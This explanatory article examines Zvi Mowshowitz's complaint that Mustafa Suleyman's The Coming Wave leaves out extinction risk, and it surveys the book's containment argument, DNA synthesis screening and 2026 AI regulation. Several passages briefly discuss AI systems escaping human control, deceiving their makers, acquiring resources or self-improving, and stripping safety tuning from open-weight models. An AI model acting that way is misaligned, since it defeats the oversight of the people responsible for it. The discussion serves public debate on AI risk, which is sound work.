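# Zvi Mowshowitz on Mustafa Suleyman's The Coming Wave and the containment of AI

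## The book, the critic and what he published

*The Coming Wave*, published in September 2023, is a book about artificial intelligence (AI) and synthetic biology, the design and making of new or altered organisms. Mustafa Suleyman, an AI entrepreneur, wrote it with Michael Bhaskar. They argue that societies must contain both technologies, meaning that they must keep the ability to control, limit and if necessary shut them down, but that containment looks almost impossible. Zvi Mowshowitz, a New York blogger who covers AI every week, commented briefly on the book within days of its release, in a post titled "AI #28: Watching and Waiting". He worked from notes on the book and a podcast interview with Suleyman. His main observation was that the book seemed to leave out human extinction, his own chief worry about AI.

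### The book and its authors

Crown published the 352-page American edition of *The Coming Wave*, subtitled *Technology, Power, and the Twenty-First Century's Greatest Dilemma*. In Britain, The Bodley Head, part of Penguin Random House, sold the book for £25 with a subtitle that begins *AI, Power*. The title page credits "Mustafa Suleyman, with Michael Bhaskar". Mitcham and Fuchs (2024), in *AI's Wave*, describe Bhaskar as a technology journalist who assisted Suleyman. Publishers Weekly's review mentions anecdotes from Suleyman's career, including DeepMind's 2012 work on an algorithm that taught itself simple computer games. Most reviewers, including Mowshowitz, treat the argument as Suleyman's.

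Rob Wiblin outlined Suleyman's career at the start of *Mustafa Suleyman on getting Washington and Silicon Valley to tame AI*, the 80,000 Hours interview that Mowshowitz later discussed. 80,000 Hours is a non-profit that advises people on careers with social impact, and Wiblin was its head of research. Suleyman left Oxford University without a degree to help set up a telephone helpline for young Muslims, and he later advised London's mayor on human rights. In 2010 he co-founded the AI company DeepMind with Demis Hassabis, a childhood friend. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and Suleyman became its head of applied AI. He moved to a policy role at the parent company in 2019, and in 2022 he left to found Inflection AI with Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn.

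He told Wiblin that he had spent a huge part of his decade at DeepMind trying to bring outsiders into the oversight of its work. The best-known attempt was a Google ethics board with nine independent members. They would have had no legal power to block a technology and would have seen only what the company chose to show them. The board took two years to set up and fell apart within a week, after a campaign against one appointee, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, led other members to resign.

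He also knew the arguments about dangerous AI long before he wrote the book. In the interview he recalled a 2011 conference in Oxford, perhaps the first proper one on the safety of human-level AI, where participants passed round a sheet of paper and wrote down when they expected such AI to arrive. So if the book leaves out extinction, it is probably not because he was unfamiliar with the subject.

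When the book appeared, Suleyman was running Inflection, which had raised more than a billion dollars, was building one of the world's largest supercomputers and offered a chatbot named Pi as a personal assistant and companion. He expected the company to train models a hundred times larger than the most capable models of the day within 18 months, so he was calling for limits on a technology he was also racing to build. He said that Inflection was "not an AGI company" and was deliberately avoiding autonomy and self-improvement, the two capabilities that worried him most. On whether companies should give powerful models away, he admitted that his position was "a bit of a total conflict of interest", since restrictions would favour well-funded firms like his own. By the time Mitcham and Fuchs reviewed the book in 2024, he was chief executive of Microsoft AI.

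Suleyman wrote for the general reader, but reviewers disagreed about whether he would reach that audience. Brad Worley, a US Air Force captain who reviewed the book for Air University Press, found it overly alarmist and thought it unlikely to attract many people outside technologist circles. But the journalist Robert Wright (2023), in *Chances of averting apocalypse rise!*, reported on 15 September that the book would enter the bestseller list the following week, and guessed that it would be the first big AI book of the ChatGPT era to shape public debate. Apple Books lists it as a finalist for the Financial Times and Schroders Business Book of the Year Award, so it found at least a business audience. Mowshowitz attributed the difference between the book and the interview to the book's intended readership.

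### Mowshowitz and his weekly posts

Mowshowitz writes the blog Don't Worry About the Vase. He describes it as now primarily about AI, though he also covers housing, education, fertility, medicine, sports and games. He usually publishes five posts a week, all free. The main version is on Substack, a newsletter service, and he keeps a second version on WordPress. The AI posts also appear on LessWrong, a forum whose members have argued about the dangers of advanced AI for many years. Some of the comments on his posts there are long technical disputes.

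One of Mowshowitz's posts each week surveys AI news under headings that mostly stay the same. *AI #27*, posted on 31 August 2023, has 25 of them. It starts with "Language Models Offer Mundane Utility", his phrase for the ordinary practical uses of chatbots, and goes on through jobs, deepfakes, regulation and technical safety research to "People Are Worried About AI Killing Everyone" and a closing page of jokes. Under each heading he lists items, typically a link or quotation with his reaction, which may be one sarcastic line or several pages of argument. In the table of contents, he bolds the sections he thinks most important that week.

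These posts are long and appear weekly. LessWrong estimated 45 minutes of reading for number 28. The following week, Mowshowitz was pleased to announce that *AI #29* was the shortest to date, though it still came to 21 minutes. He published number 165 on 23 April 2026, 137 weeks after number 28, so he had not skipped a week. *Pick Your Poison*, the notes to The Cognitive Revolution, a podcast on which he has been a guest eleven times, calls his blog "the closest thing the field has to a running chronicle".

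On Don't Worry About the Vase, Mowshowitz calls himself a journalist but warns readers that he works too quickly to check every fact fully and that some errors will get through. He promises to correct mistakes in the online version and to signal how far he trusts the source behind each item. He does this in his remark about the book, which he opens by telling readers what he had seen.

### What he published about the book

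Mowshowitz published "AI #28: Watching and Waiting" on 7 September 2023. The passage on Suleyman is in "The Week in Audio", the section for podcasts, interviews and recorded talks, which that week also included a CNN interview with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and an interview with Sam Altman of OpenAI. Mowshowitz called Suleyman's interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast the main audio event of the week and listed it among the highlights in his introduction. The podcast directory Podcast Addict dates the episode to 1 September and gives its length as 59 minutes. Mowshowitz joked about the length, questioning whether anything under an hour could count as an 80,000 Hours podcast.

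Most of what Mowshowitz wrote concerns the interview. Before listing his comments on it, he said he was glad Suleyman had engaged with the questions and warned that some of the comments would be harsh. His assessment of the book is two sentences long, about fifty words in all. He wrote that he "got to see notes on Suleyman's new book", that the book and podcast were broadly consistent, and that they differed mainly in the book's appeal to ordinary readers and its silence on extinction. He does not say whether he read the book, who made the notes, or how full they were.

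This limits what his verdict can establish. Notes are decent evidence of what a book contains. If they record an argument about the spread of cheap technology, the argument is very probably there. But they are much poorer evidence of what a book leaves out, because the note-taker may have skipped a sentence or a page. Mowshowitz's most pointed observation is that extinction is missing, which is best taken to mean that the subject was not prominent enough to make it into the notes. Anyone who wants to know whether the book leaves it out entirely has to check the text or reviews by people who read it. His comments on the interview are better supported because he was responding to Suleyman's own words, but his comparison of the book with the interview still relies partly on the notes.

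Mowshowitz does not appear to have published a separate review of the book on Substack, WordPress or LessWrong. Peter McCluskey wrote the LessWrong post titled "The Coming Wave", which could easily be mistaken for Mowshowitz's. McCluskey also published it on his own blog, as Bayesian Investor's *The Coming Wave* (2023), on 28 September, three weeks after "AI #28". It is a full review with quotations, a four-star rating and comments on particular recommendations, and it offers an independent check on what Mowshowitz inferred from the notes.

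### The terms of the argument

Suleyman and Mowshowitz share a vocabulary that is common in discussions of AI safety, though they sometimes apply it to different dangers.

*Alignment* means making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend. Companies already attempt a modest form of it when they train chatbots not to help with crimes. Whether the same methods would work on a system smarter than the people training it is a much harder question, and Mowshowitz wrote in "AI #28" that he was pessimistic about it. *Superintelligence* is AI that is far more capable than humans at nearly all mental work. Mowshowitz calls it ASI (artificial superintelligence) and distinguishes it from AGI (artificial general intelligence), which roughly matches the full range of human abilities. He expects ASI to follow AGI quickly. When another writer forecast AGI in two to eight years, he replied that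 ASI would then take far less than another two to eight years.

An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's future. Suleyman also uses "existential" to describe threats to governments. Bayesian Investor quotes him on "an existential threat to nation-states", by which he means an upheaval of the geopolitical order. A state can collapse while nearly all of its citizens survive, so a warning about such a threat is not necessarily a warning about human extinction.

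*Misuse* is harm that people do with an AI system that carries out their wishes. Suleyman gave 80,000 Hours the example of a model that coaches someone through making a pathogen by suggesting where to buy equipment and helping when the laboratory work goes wrong. *Loss of control* is harm that arises because humans can no longer direct or stop AI systems. Suleyman calls this "autonomy". He said it would come closer with systems built to set their own goals and use any tools they like without human oversight, and with recursive self-improvement, in which a system rewrites its own code and retrains itself. He considered misuse urgent and put loss of control about ten years away, though he said he meant only "medium term" and gave "a nontrivial percentage" to some kind of existential threat within that time.

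Misuse and loss of control call for different remedies. Perfect alignment would not prevent misuse, because a system that faithfully obeys its user will also obey one who wants to kill people. Restricting who can use a system does not prevent loss of control if nobody can direct the system. Mowshowitz made this distinction in "AI #28" while discussing limits on access to AGI. He wrote that such limits are a way of dealing with dangerous users once alignment is solved. Without a solution, he thought wide access would kill everyone, and he would allow at most a tightly isolated system that its keepers treated as a threat.

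*Open weights* bear on both dangers. A model's weights are the numbers, adjusted in training, that determine how it behaves. Once a company publishes them, anyone with suitable hardware can run and modify the model, and the company cannot take it back. People often call this "open sourcing". Facebook had done it with its language model Llama 2, and Wiblin asked Suleyman how easily a stranger could strip out the safety tuning. Suleyman thought it would be "pretty hard" and a job for experts. He also believed, though he was not completely sure, that developers could remove material on biological weapons before and during training and that others would struggle to put it back. Mowshowitz was far less confident in such safeguards. He wrote that whoever releases a model's weights is in effect releasing a fully unaligned version two days later, because somebody who wants that version will make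 it. His remark concerns the tuning and does not address Suleyman's point about dangerous knowledge that a model never learned.

Suleyman saw no material increase in catastrophic risk from Llama 2 and thought it good that such models were available. But he worried about successors a hundred to ten thousand times larger, which could give individuals the kind of power that only organisations or states have now. He did not claim to know how to stop their release. Someone had told him that it would be like trying to stop rain by catching it in your hands, and he called the comparison "absolutely spot on".

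## How containment is meant to work

Suleyman doubts that anyone could stop the release of powerful open models because, he argues, people have almost never held back a useful technology for long. He called the first chapter of *The Coming Wave* "Containment Is Not Possible" and the thirteenth "Containment Must Be Possible". In between, he explains why technologies spread, why AI and synthetic biology are harder to control than earlier ones, and why governments are poorly equipped to control them. He proposes ten steps toward containment only in the last chapter.

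### Waves of technology

*FROM THE PAGE* (Suleyman, 2025), an extract from the book's third chapter, describes containment as the power to restrain a technology or shut it down at any stage, from the first prototype to everyday use. This can mean stopping a technology from spreading at all or limiting the harm once it is everywhere. In *Containment for AI*, Suleyman (2024) stressed the milder meaning, writing that he did not want to stop AI or seal it in a box, although rogue malware and engineered pathogens do need to be sealed in one.

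Suleyman claims that almost every important technology in history has become cheaper and easier to use and then spread widely. He calls this a "seemingly immutable law". In the 1440s Gutenberg had the only printing press in Europe, and fifty years later there were about a thousand. Eight years after inventing the first practical car, Carl Benz had sold 69 of them, but a century later the world had more than two billion internal combustion engines. Suleyman uses "wave" to mean the worldwide spread of a generation of technology built around one general-purpose invention, such as electricity. According to Worley, Suleyman counts 24 earlier general-purpose technologies and treats the present wave as the 25th.

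As a technology spreads, its inventors lose control of what people do with it. Edison meant the phonograph to record people's thoughts and help the blind, and was horrified when most buyers wanted music. The makers of refrigerators did not intend to damage the ozone layer. Rulers who tried to resist a new technology mostly failed, as the Ottoman Empire did with the printing press. Suleyman admits that nuclear weapons look like an exception, since only a few states have them and nobody has used one in war since 1945. But he points to the thousands of warheads still deployed, the states that want their own and a long list of accidents, and concludes that they are "a very partial and uneasy exception".

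Mitcham and Fuchs object that professional historians of technology would find the wave metaphor simplistic. Suleyman's best reply is that his argument rests on the record of falling prices and rising numbers, which anyone can check without the metaphor. He also denies that technology is bound to do harm, and blames failures on the institutions and interests around it. But he draws his law from technologies that became foundational, so his record would leave out any technology that people had successfully suppressed.

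Containment can mean stopping a technology from spreading or making it safe once it has spread. The book lists planes among the inventions that spread without limit. Yet in Axios' *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman* (2023), an interview from the week of publication, Suleyman cited "unbelievably safe" aircraft as a successful case of containment, which he credited to strict licensing. Refrigerators also became widespread, and governments later phased out their ozone-destroying chemicals under the Montreal Protocol of 1987. So history supports him on how hard it is to stop a technology from spreading, but much less on how hard it is to make a widespread technology safe.

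### Four features and three incentives

Suleyman expects AI and synthetic biology to be harder to control than aircraft because of four features the two technologies share. A reader's notes on his seventh chapter, *Four features of the coming wave that make containment challenging*, explain each.

*Asymmetry* means that cheap tools let a few people do great damage to a much stronger opponent. The study guide publisher SuperSummary retells Suleyman's example from the weeks after Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. A group of software engineers, drone hobbyists and soldiers used drones fitted with small explosives to destroy vehicles and a supply base, forcing Russian troops to retreat. Terrorists could exploit the same imbalance. One engineered pathogen could start a pandemic, and defending a whole population costs far more than attacking it.

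*Hyper-evolution* is improvement too fast for laws and institutions to keep up with. In his 2024 essay, Suleyman wrote that the computation used to train large AI models had grown a billionfold in ten years. *Omni-use* means one technology serves many purposes, good and bad. An AI system that searches for new medicines can also search for poisons, so it is hard to write a ban on the dangerous use that doesn't also block the valuable one.

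*Autonomy* is the ability of a system to act without human direction. In their own summary of the book, Suleyman and Bhaskar predicted that "artificial capable intelligence", a stage between the chatbots of 2023 and AGI, would arrive within two to five years. They suggested testing for it by whether an AI could go onto the internet and make a million dollars on its own. Autonomy could lead to loss of control, whereas asymmetry and omni-use matter mainly because they make misuse worse.

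Three incentives keep development going. The first that Suleyman lists is national rivalry, and his example is AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. More than 280 million people watched, and the match became known as China's "Sputnik moment" for AI. Another incentive is profit, because a company that passes up an advantage loses customers to one that takes it. Scientists also build their reputations by publishing, so new methods soon reach anyone who can follow them. A country or company that stopped alone would give up the benefits and still face the risks, so Suleyman thinks voluntary bans are unlikely.

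### Weak states and the dilemma

Containing a technology is mostly a job for governments, and Suleyman thinks they are losing the ability to do it. He describes a "grand bargain" in which citizens let the state monopolise force and in return expect order, public services and protection from the side effects of new technology. Business Monthly's *Mustafa Suleyman's The Next Wave Explores How To Contain AI* quotes his list of governments' existing troubles: "declining trust, entrenched inequality, polarized politics". AI and synthetic biology would add new forms of violence, misinformation, unemployment and catastrophic accidents, which he calls "fragility amplifiers". One of his examples is WannaCry, a 2017 cyberattack that used a hacking tool leaked from an American intelligence agency.

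Suleyman expects power to become both more concentrated and more dispersed. Giant companies and authoritarian governments would gain from AI, but so would small groups that want to live outside the state's control. He told Axios that even a dictatorship with better surveillance would have "more surface area" for its enemies to attack. He argues that the world needs strong states to contain the wave, but also that the wave weakens them. This argument is partly circular, though that doesn't make it wrong.

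This leads to what Suleyman calls the dilemma. If societies leave the technology open, sooner or later somebody causes a catastrophe, by malice or accident. If they try to rule that out, they may end up watching everyone all the time. He doesn't think they can stop inventing either, since he believes that stagnant societies tend to collapse and that the world needs new technology for problems such as climate change and ageing populations. That leaves a "narrow path" between openness and closure.

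Suleyman says that each catastrophe he describes may be unlikely, but that disaster or dystopia comes "sooner or later". Both can be true if the risk continues year after year. A constant 1 per cent chance per year adds up to about 63 per cent over a century (1 − 0.99^100), and he expects the yearly risk to grow as the tools get cheaper. His conclusion therefore depends on defences failing to keep up, which is much less certain than the spread of the technology.

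### The ten steps

Suleyman arranges his ten steps as layers, from the details of code and DNA out to international treaties and public opinion.

| Step | What he proposes | What it should prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Technical safety | An "Apollo program" for AI safety and biosafety; a minimum share of research budgets for safety; a dependable off switch | Accidents, and systems that nobody can stop |
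| Audits | Outside access to systems; testers who attack them to find faults | Safety claims that nobody can check |
| Choke points | Controls on scarce inputs such as advanced chips | Spread that outruns regulators and defences |
| Makers | Critics who help build the technology; developers who include controls from the start | Safety as an afterthought |
| Businesses | Companies whose structure combines profit with a social purpose | A heedless commercial race |
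| Governments | Licences, technical expertise inside the state, taxes on automation, retraining | Unsupervised development, and states that cannot respond |
| Alliances | A counterpart to the nuclear treaty; an international AI Audit Authority | Dangerous work moving to the most permissive country |
| Culture | Openness about failures; a habit of precaution | Hidden mistakes that others repeat |
| Movements | Public pressure on everyone involved | Leaders who ignore the problem |
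| Coherence | Coordination of the other nine | Gaps between separate programmes |

Most people Suleyman talks to want only regulation, and they point to cars, planes and medicines as precedents. He calls this "the classic pessimism-averse answer". Pessimism aversion is his term for the habit of looking away from frightening conclusions. His plan includes licensing, but he thinks no law will work without engineers who can build safe systems, auditors who can check them and voters who care.

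Choke points are meant to gain time, a more modest aim than that of the other measures. A few companies dominate advanced chip production, so a government can slow AI by controlling chip sales. Suleyman does not expect choke points to hold forever, but he hopes that regulators and defenders will use the delay. He told Axios that the reasoning behind export controls on China could also apply at home, to limit who develops the most powerful systems.

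Suleyman sets two different standards for how well containment must work. In *The Coming Wave* he demands "watertight answers", and if one person can cause a catastrophe, a single gap may be enough to allow one. In the 2024 essay he calls containment only a "first critical step". The second standard is easier to meet, and a measure that stops most attackers is clearly worth having, but it would not remove the danger he uses to justify the plan.

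### A DNA synthesiser

Suleyman's example of a dangerous tool comes from a seminar he attended shortly before the COVID-19 pandemic. A professor showed how quickly the price was falling for DNA synthesisers, which make strands of DNA to order. A benchtop model cost a few tens of thousands of dollars. The professor concluded that one person with the right training probably "has the capacity to kill a billion people". Others in the room insisted that there must be controls somewhere. Suleyman was shaken but said nothing, and the group went out to dinner.

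He offers no calculation to support the figure, and the danger is still in dispute. In June 2026 he signed an open letter, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, which the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) helped to organise. Nucleic acids are DNA and RNA. The signatories described the evidence on AI and present-day biological threats as "genuinely mixed", but thought AI might well erode the barriers of expertise that have kept most people from making biological weapons.

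Five months later the White House issued a policy that puts several of his steps into practice. Hayley Severance and Jake Jordan of the Nuclear Threat Initiative explain it in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Recipients of federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA and benchtop synthesisers from certified suppliers. The suppliers must check orders for dangerous sequences, verify their customers and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop machines must refuse any job that an approved screening system has not authorised, apart from limited offline use under set conditions. This last requirement is technical safety in Suleyman's sense, because the control is inside the device.

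The policy also requires the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, to audit the screening systems and test suppliers with mock attacks. The government used to rely largely on suppliers' own assurances. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution. That gives universities a reason to develop the cautious culture that was missing from the seminar.

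Synthetic DNA is a natural choke point because many users depend on comparatively few suppliers. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) of the biosecurity organisation Sentinel Bio set a target for more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030. They also want DNA to stay cheap and easy for legitimate customers to buy, a small version of Suleyman's narrow path. Even if they meet the target, up to a fifth of suppliers might not screen.

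The synthesis industry shows why Suleyman wants to change businesses' incentives as well as makers' intentions. Synthesis companies formed a consortium in 2009 to develop voluntary safeguards, but the careful ones had to compete with firms that avoided the cost. Executives from several synthesis companies signed the June letter asking Congress to require screening. But the letter is a campaign by experts and executives, well short of the popular movement Suleyman has in mind.

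The policy leaves large gaps. It does not bind privately funded laboratories or individuals, so the garage experimenter of the seminar could still buy from a supplier that does no screening. Two bills in Congress could extend it to the whole American market. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese newspaper's account of a report in *Science*, reports further objections from Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University that the rules apply only in the United States and only to new machines, and that manufacturers need not buy back the many synthesisers already in use. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, points to parallel efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand, and thinks foreign suppliers might adopt screening without a treaty, to keep their American customers.

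The case partly supports both of Suleyman's chapter titles. A government can put a lock on a synthesiser and make suppliers check orders, so some containment is possible. But the policy will not take full effect until October 2027, eighteen years after the industry began its voluntary effort, and by then laboratories will have many unlocked machines.

### Government powers and delay in 2026

The European Union has gone furthest towards the audits and government powers over AI that Suleyman wanted. The Next Web reported in "The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%" (August 2026) that since 2 August the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, and restrict their sale in Europe. It can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

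These powers are weaker than the licensing he proposed, because a company can train a model without the Commission's permission. They also may not cover companies' internal tests of their models. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think the law's exemption for research applies to those tests.

In "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" (November 2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, outlined a law meant to gain time. It would make leading AI companies wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. It would also require risk assessments and outside testing, and let the government block risky training. Amodei opposes a general pause. The wait has the same aim as Suleyman's choke points, but it deals directly with hyper-evolution because it slows the use of AI in research instead of the supply of chips.

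Two or three months might be enough time to test a model, but it is not enough to write new rules in response to the results. The White House, for example, issued its DNA policy 15 months after its own deadline. Amodei's plan is also only a proposal, and David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has called it "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to restrain. Suleyman admitted to the same conflict of interest in 2023.

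### Reviewers' objections to the plan

Mitcham and Fuchs find many of the ten steps "deeply naive and unrealistic". Their main example is the Apollo programme for AI safety. They borrow the economist Richard Nelson's contrast between putting a man on the moon and lifting people out of poverty. The moon landing was a hard problem with a clear goal, whereas poverty involves people with conflicting interests and no agreed test of success. They think AI safety is more like poverty. They also doubt that any country or international body could detect and prevent dangerous AI development around the world.

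Suleyman can answer that Apollo is his model for technical research only, and that he added treaties, audits and movements because engineering cannot settle a political problem. He also concedes that there is no "functional 'we'" to carry out the plan, and proposes to build one, but this does not answer Mitcham and Fuchs's question about enforcement. They do grant that European and American moves to regulate AI can count as attempts at two of his steps, and the Commission's new powers support that point.

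Worley considers most or all of the steps "grandiose and largely unattainable" because of bureaucracy and cost. Diplomatic Courier's *Keeping AIs in their box* suggests that political inertia and geopolitics may prevent containment. Suleyman agrees that nobody yet has a workable plan. Worley seems too pessimistic about individual steps, since a government has now adopted parts of several in its DNA policy, but that policy does little to rebut his doubts about all ten together.

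Suleyman could answer Worley's charge that the book is alarmist by citing pessimism aversion. That may well explain why the people at the seminar went to dinner, but it is a weak reply to a critic, because somebody can dislike a frightening conclusion and still have good reasons for rejecting it.

Worley also complains that the book lacks detailed discussion of synthetic biology, which he attributes to Suleyman's background in AI. This is too strong, since the book has a chapter on biology that covers gene editing among other things, and it returns to engineered pathogens elsewhere. But that chapter is 13 pages long, compared with 28 for the one on AI, which is thin for a technology that Suleyman presents as half of the wave. More on biology might also have helped his case for containment, because a supplier can refuse to ship DNA, while nobody can recall an AI model whose weights are already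 public.

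## What Mowshowitz found missing from the book

Worley, Mitcham and Fuchs mostly ask whether Suleyman's plan could work, while Mowshowitz's complaint is about the danger it is meant to prevent. He thought Suleyman had written for ordinary readers about the risks of AI but left out the risk that it kills everyone.

### From suspicion to verdict

In "AI #25", posted three weeks before "AI #28", Mowshowitz discussed the book's website and an article Suleyman had written with the political scientist Ian Bremmer for *Foreign Affairs*. He took the phrase "the containment problem" as "a big hint" that Suleyman had deliberately left out the difficulty of alignment, though he meant to withhold judgement until the book appeared. He found more to object to in the article, where Suleyman and Bremmer worried about AI reaching criminals, hostile states and lone attackers. Mowshowitz answered that a system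 could threaten all of humanity as soon as somebody built it, even if it never spread. As far as he could tell, Suleyman did not believe in extinction risks, except perhaps from human misuse. He gave Suleyman credit for arriving at similar policies anyway, but thought the calculation looked very different once that risk was left out.

The 80,000 Hours interview gave Mowshowitz a better idea of what Suleyman believed. In "AI #28" he called much of the thinking in the interview "very good" and Suleyman's openness "refreshing", and he wanted more of the same. He wrote that the book was "clearly aiming to be normie-friendly", meaning suited to ordinary people, and that it "conspicuously does not discuss extinction risks". He added that Suleyman was "even downplaying details of the less extreme downsides he emphasizes more".

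Mowshowitz also called the book and the interview broadly consistent, so he was not accusing Suleyman of contradicting himself. But his word "conspicuously" implies that Suleyman knew what he was leaving out, and the interview is the best evidence on whether he did.

### What Suleyman told 80,000 Hours

Much of the conversation was about how fast AI would grow and who would get it. Suleyman told 80,000 Hours that companies would be training models a thousand times larger within three years. In 2023, he said on Making Sense, the writer Sam Harris's podcast, that Inflection's latest models had used about five billion times as much computation as the program that learned Atari games at DeepMind ten years earlier.

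Meanwhile, models with older abilities were getting smaller and cheaper. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. By 2023, Suleyman said, people were getting similar abilities from models with about 2 billion. He expected open models to stay two to three years behind the best private ones for at least five years.

These figures make his warning more urgent than it sounded. He had said that "naïve open source" would almost certainly cause a catastrophe in 20 years. If private companies reached a thousandfold increase in three years and open models followed two or three years later, then by about 2029 anyone could download a system of the size that worried him. A catastrophe need not follow at once, but 20 years seems too long an estimate.

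Suleyman compared this spread of power to social media, which gave individuals the reach of a newspaper without its legal responsibilities. Wiblin then asked him, on behalf of several listeners, whether Inflection was speeding up a race towards the capabilities he feared. Suleyman replied that the "primary threat to the nation-state" was the proliferation of power rather than the existence of the models. He considered authoritarian control of centralised power equally bad. This answered a slightly different question, because a listener who fears extinction is asking about more than the survival of states.

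Suleyman did go on to discuss AI escaping control. He said he was not in the "intelligence explosion camp", which thinks a sufficiently capable model might suddenly escape, deceive its makers and acquire resources. He called this thinking a distraction that treats software too much like a person. He thought a very large training run was not dangerous in itself, and that the danger would come from adding autonomy and recursive self-improvement, which he would step back from when necessary. He also thought that his staying out of the race would not slow it, since governments, companies and researchers had strong reasons to continue.

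Suleyman even expected alignment to get easier as models grew. He recalled that critics had once said language models would always be toxic and biased, but developers had found larger models easier to steer. Elsewhere in "AI #28", though not in reply to Suleyman, Mowshowitz described a worry that fixes which work on weaker systems may fail on a system capable enough to find their flaws. Suleyman's evidence came from chatbots, so it could not show what would happen with such a system.

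Near the end, Wiblin pointed out that ten years is not long to solve a hard problem, even if misaligned AI is no threat before then. Suleyman apologised for seeming to trivialise the subject and said he had been talking about "the tactics of talking about these things publicly". He called misalignment "a super critical issue" and wanted ten times as many people working on it.

That exchange strongly supports Mowshowitz's suspicion that the omission was deliberate. It also shows that he was wrong to guess earlier that Suleyman took only misuse seriously as a route to extinction. Suleyman thought AI escaping human control was a real possibility, but he considered it less pressing than misuse and a poor way to open a conversation with the public.

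### Whether the book mentions extinction

Suleyman does mention extinction risk. Besides the warning about nation-states, McCluskey's review quotes a later one about "an existential risk to the species", which almost certainly means humanity as a whole. So taken literally, Mowshowitz's claim that the book does not discuss extinction risks is wrong, unless a passing mention doesn't count as discussion.

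Mowshowitz was closer to the truth about the book's emphasis. McCluskey found Suleyman "mostly" vague about what failure looks like, and warned that the two quotations make the book sound more frightening than it is. He suggested that the book's tone is calm because Suleyman may have assumed readers would not believe a more frightened author, or may have resigned himself to humanity taking a big gamble. McCluskey thought it was probably some of both.

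McCluskey also noticed that Suleyman gives only one sentence to his advice to avoid recursive self-improvement and autonomy. He wondered whether Suleyman considered those limits any more important than a ban on using AI in election campaigns. When Wiblin asked Suleyman which voluntary commitments should become law, he named audits of model size, rules against helping people make weapons, and the election ban. He did not mention self-improvement or autonomy, although earlier in the interview he had described them as the capabilities that could bring an existential threat closer. The book's weak emphasis on loss of control thus extended to the laws he asked for when speaking to an audience that already worried about it.

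The claim that Suleyman played down lesser harms is harder to judge. Harris told Suleyman on Making Sense that the book was a surprise because "you are more worried than I realized". Harris thought it gave the risks enough weight, especially with synthetic biology included. But he was comparing the book with conversations several years earlier, in which DeepMind's founders had seemed fairly confident of solving the problems, while Mowshowitz was comparing it with a new and unusually frank interview. One commenter on McCluskey's review agreed with Mowshowitz, having heard podcasts in which Suleyman seemed to put more weight on the risks than he did in the book.

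Mowshowitz's criticism is open to dispute, because the book describes drone attacks, leaked cyberweapons and the seminar on DNA synthesisers, and Worley found it too alarmist. Suleyman may have softened some details, but a reader could not finish the book thinking that he expected only minor trouble.

### Two meanings of "existential"

Some of the disagreement comes from the word "existential". Suleyman applies it to nation-states, which is correct in ordinary English, where a company, a government or a species can face an existential threat. People who work on AI safety usually reserve the word for threats to humanity. A reviewer who reports only that Suleyman warns of an "existential threat" leaves it unclear whether he means a threat to nation-states or to humanity.

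An engineered disease that killed a billion people would be the worst disaster in recorded history and could bring down many governments, but about seven billion people would survive and could rebuild. Extinction would leave no one to rebuild, which is why Mowshowitz treats it as a separate problem rather than a more severe disaster.

Suleyman used both meanings in his talk with 80,000 Hours. He had just been discussing runaway self-improvement when he gave "some kind of existential threat" a nontrivial chance within a decade, so he was probably thinking of humanity. But he was talking about the stability of states when he defended Inflection's training plans. Someone who heard only one of these answers could misunderstand what he feared.

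Mowshowitz was strict about the word "existential", and that August he examined other writers' language as well as Suleyman's. In a *Rolling Stone* article, Lorena O'Neil described the worsening of racism and sexism by AI as "an existential concern". Mowshowitz accused people who argue this way of trying to "steal the word existential". He would probably not have accepted a warning about nation-states in place of one about extinction. This strictness is useful because people who use the same word for different dangers can think they agree on a policy when they do not.

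### The case for leaving extinction out

One of Suleyman's two reasons for saying little about superintelligence was that it made policymakers harder to persuade. He told 80,000 Hours that he had tried to frame the book around "the nation-state and stability" because people of different politics want a state that works. National security officials understood misuse at once because they already think about hostile governments and terrorists. But policymakers thought talk of superintelligence was speculative and concluded that it was not their business. People who had barely heard of AGI knew about paperclips, from a thought experiment in which an AI told to make paperclips turns the whole world into them. Suleyman believed that such talk was still driving away potential allies in 2020.

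McCluskey's experience gives this argument some support. In his review, he recalled trying to convince superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting contests, that AI would transform society in a decade or so. He mostly failed, and he thought this was because his claims were so unusual that many of the forecasters wanted more proof than he could give in a few hours. Readers with less practice at weighing unusual predictions might well stop reading if the first chapter discussed human extinction.

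Yet Suleyman makes the same unusual claim about rapid change, so leaving out extinction only partly removes the difficulty. McCluskey guessed that 2 per cent of readers would change their minds. He thought most people would struggle to tell the warnings from the usual technology hype, and he did not know what Suleyman should have done better.

Suleyman's other reason was that he disagreed about priorities. He said on Making Sense that the idea of a self-improving AI taking over had "consumed way more time than the idea justifies". He wanted more attention for misinformation and for tools that make it easier to exercise power, though he added that he cared "very deeply" about existential risk.

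Suleyman also dismissed as "complete nonsense" a plan that some safety researchers had once favoured, in which a company would keep a powerful AI in a sealed box and question it until the company had proved the system safe. He argued from history that once somebody has an idea, many others reach nearly the same one within weeks, months or a few years. This is a good objection to relying on one company's box, but it is no reason to worry less about superintelligence, because a system that its makers cannot control becomes more dangerous if others can soon build their own.

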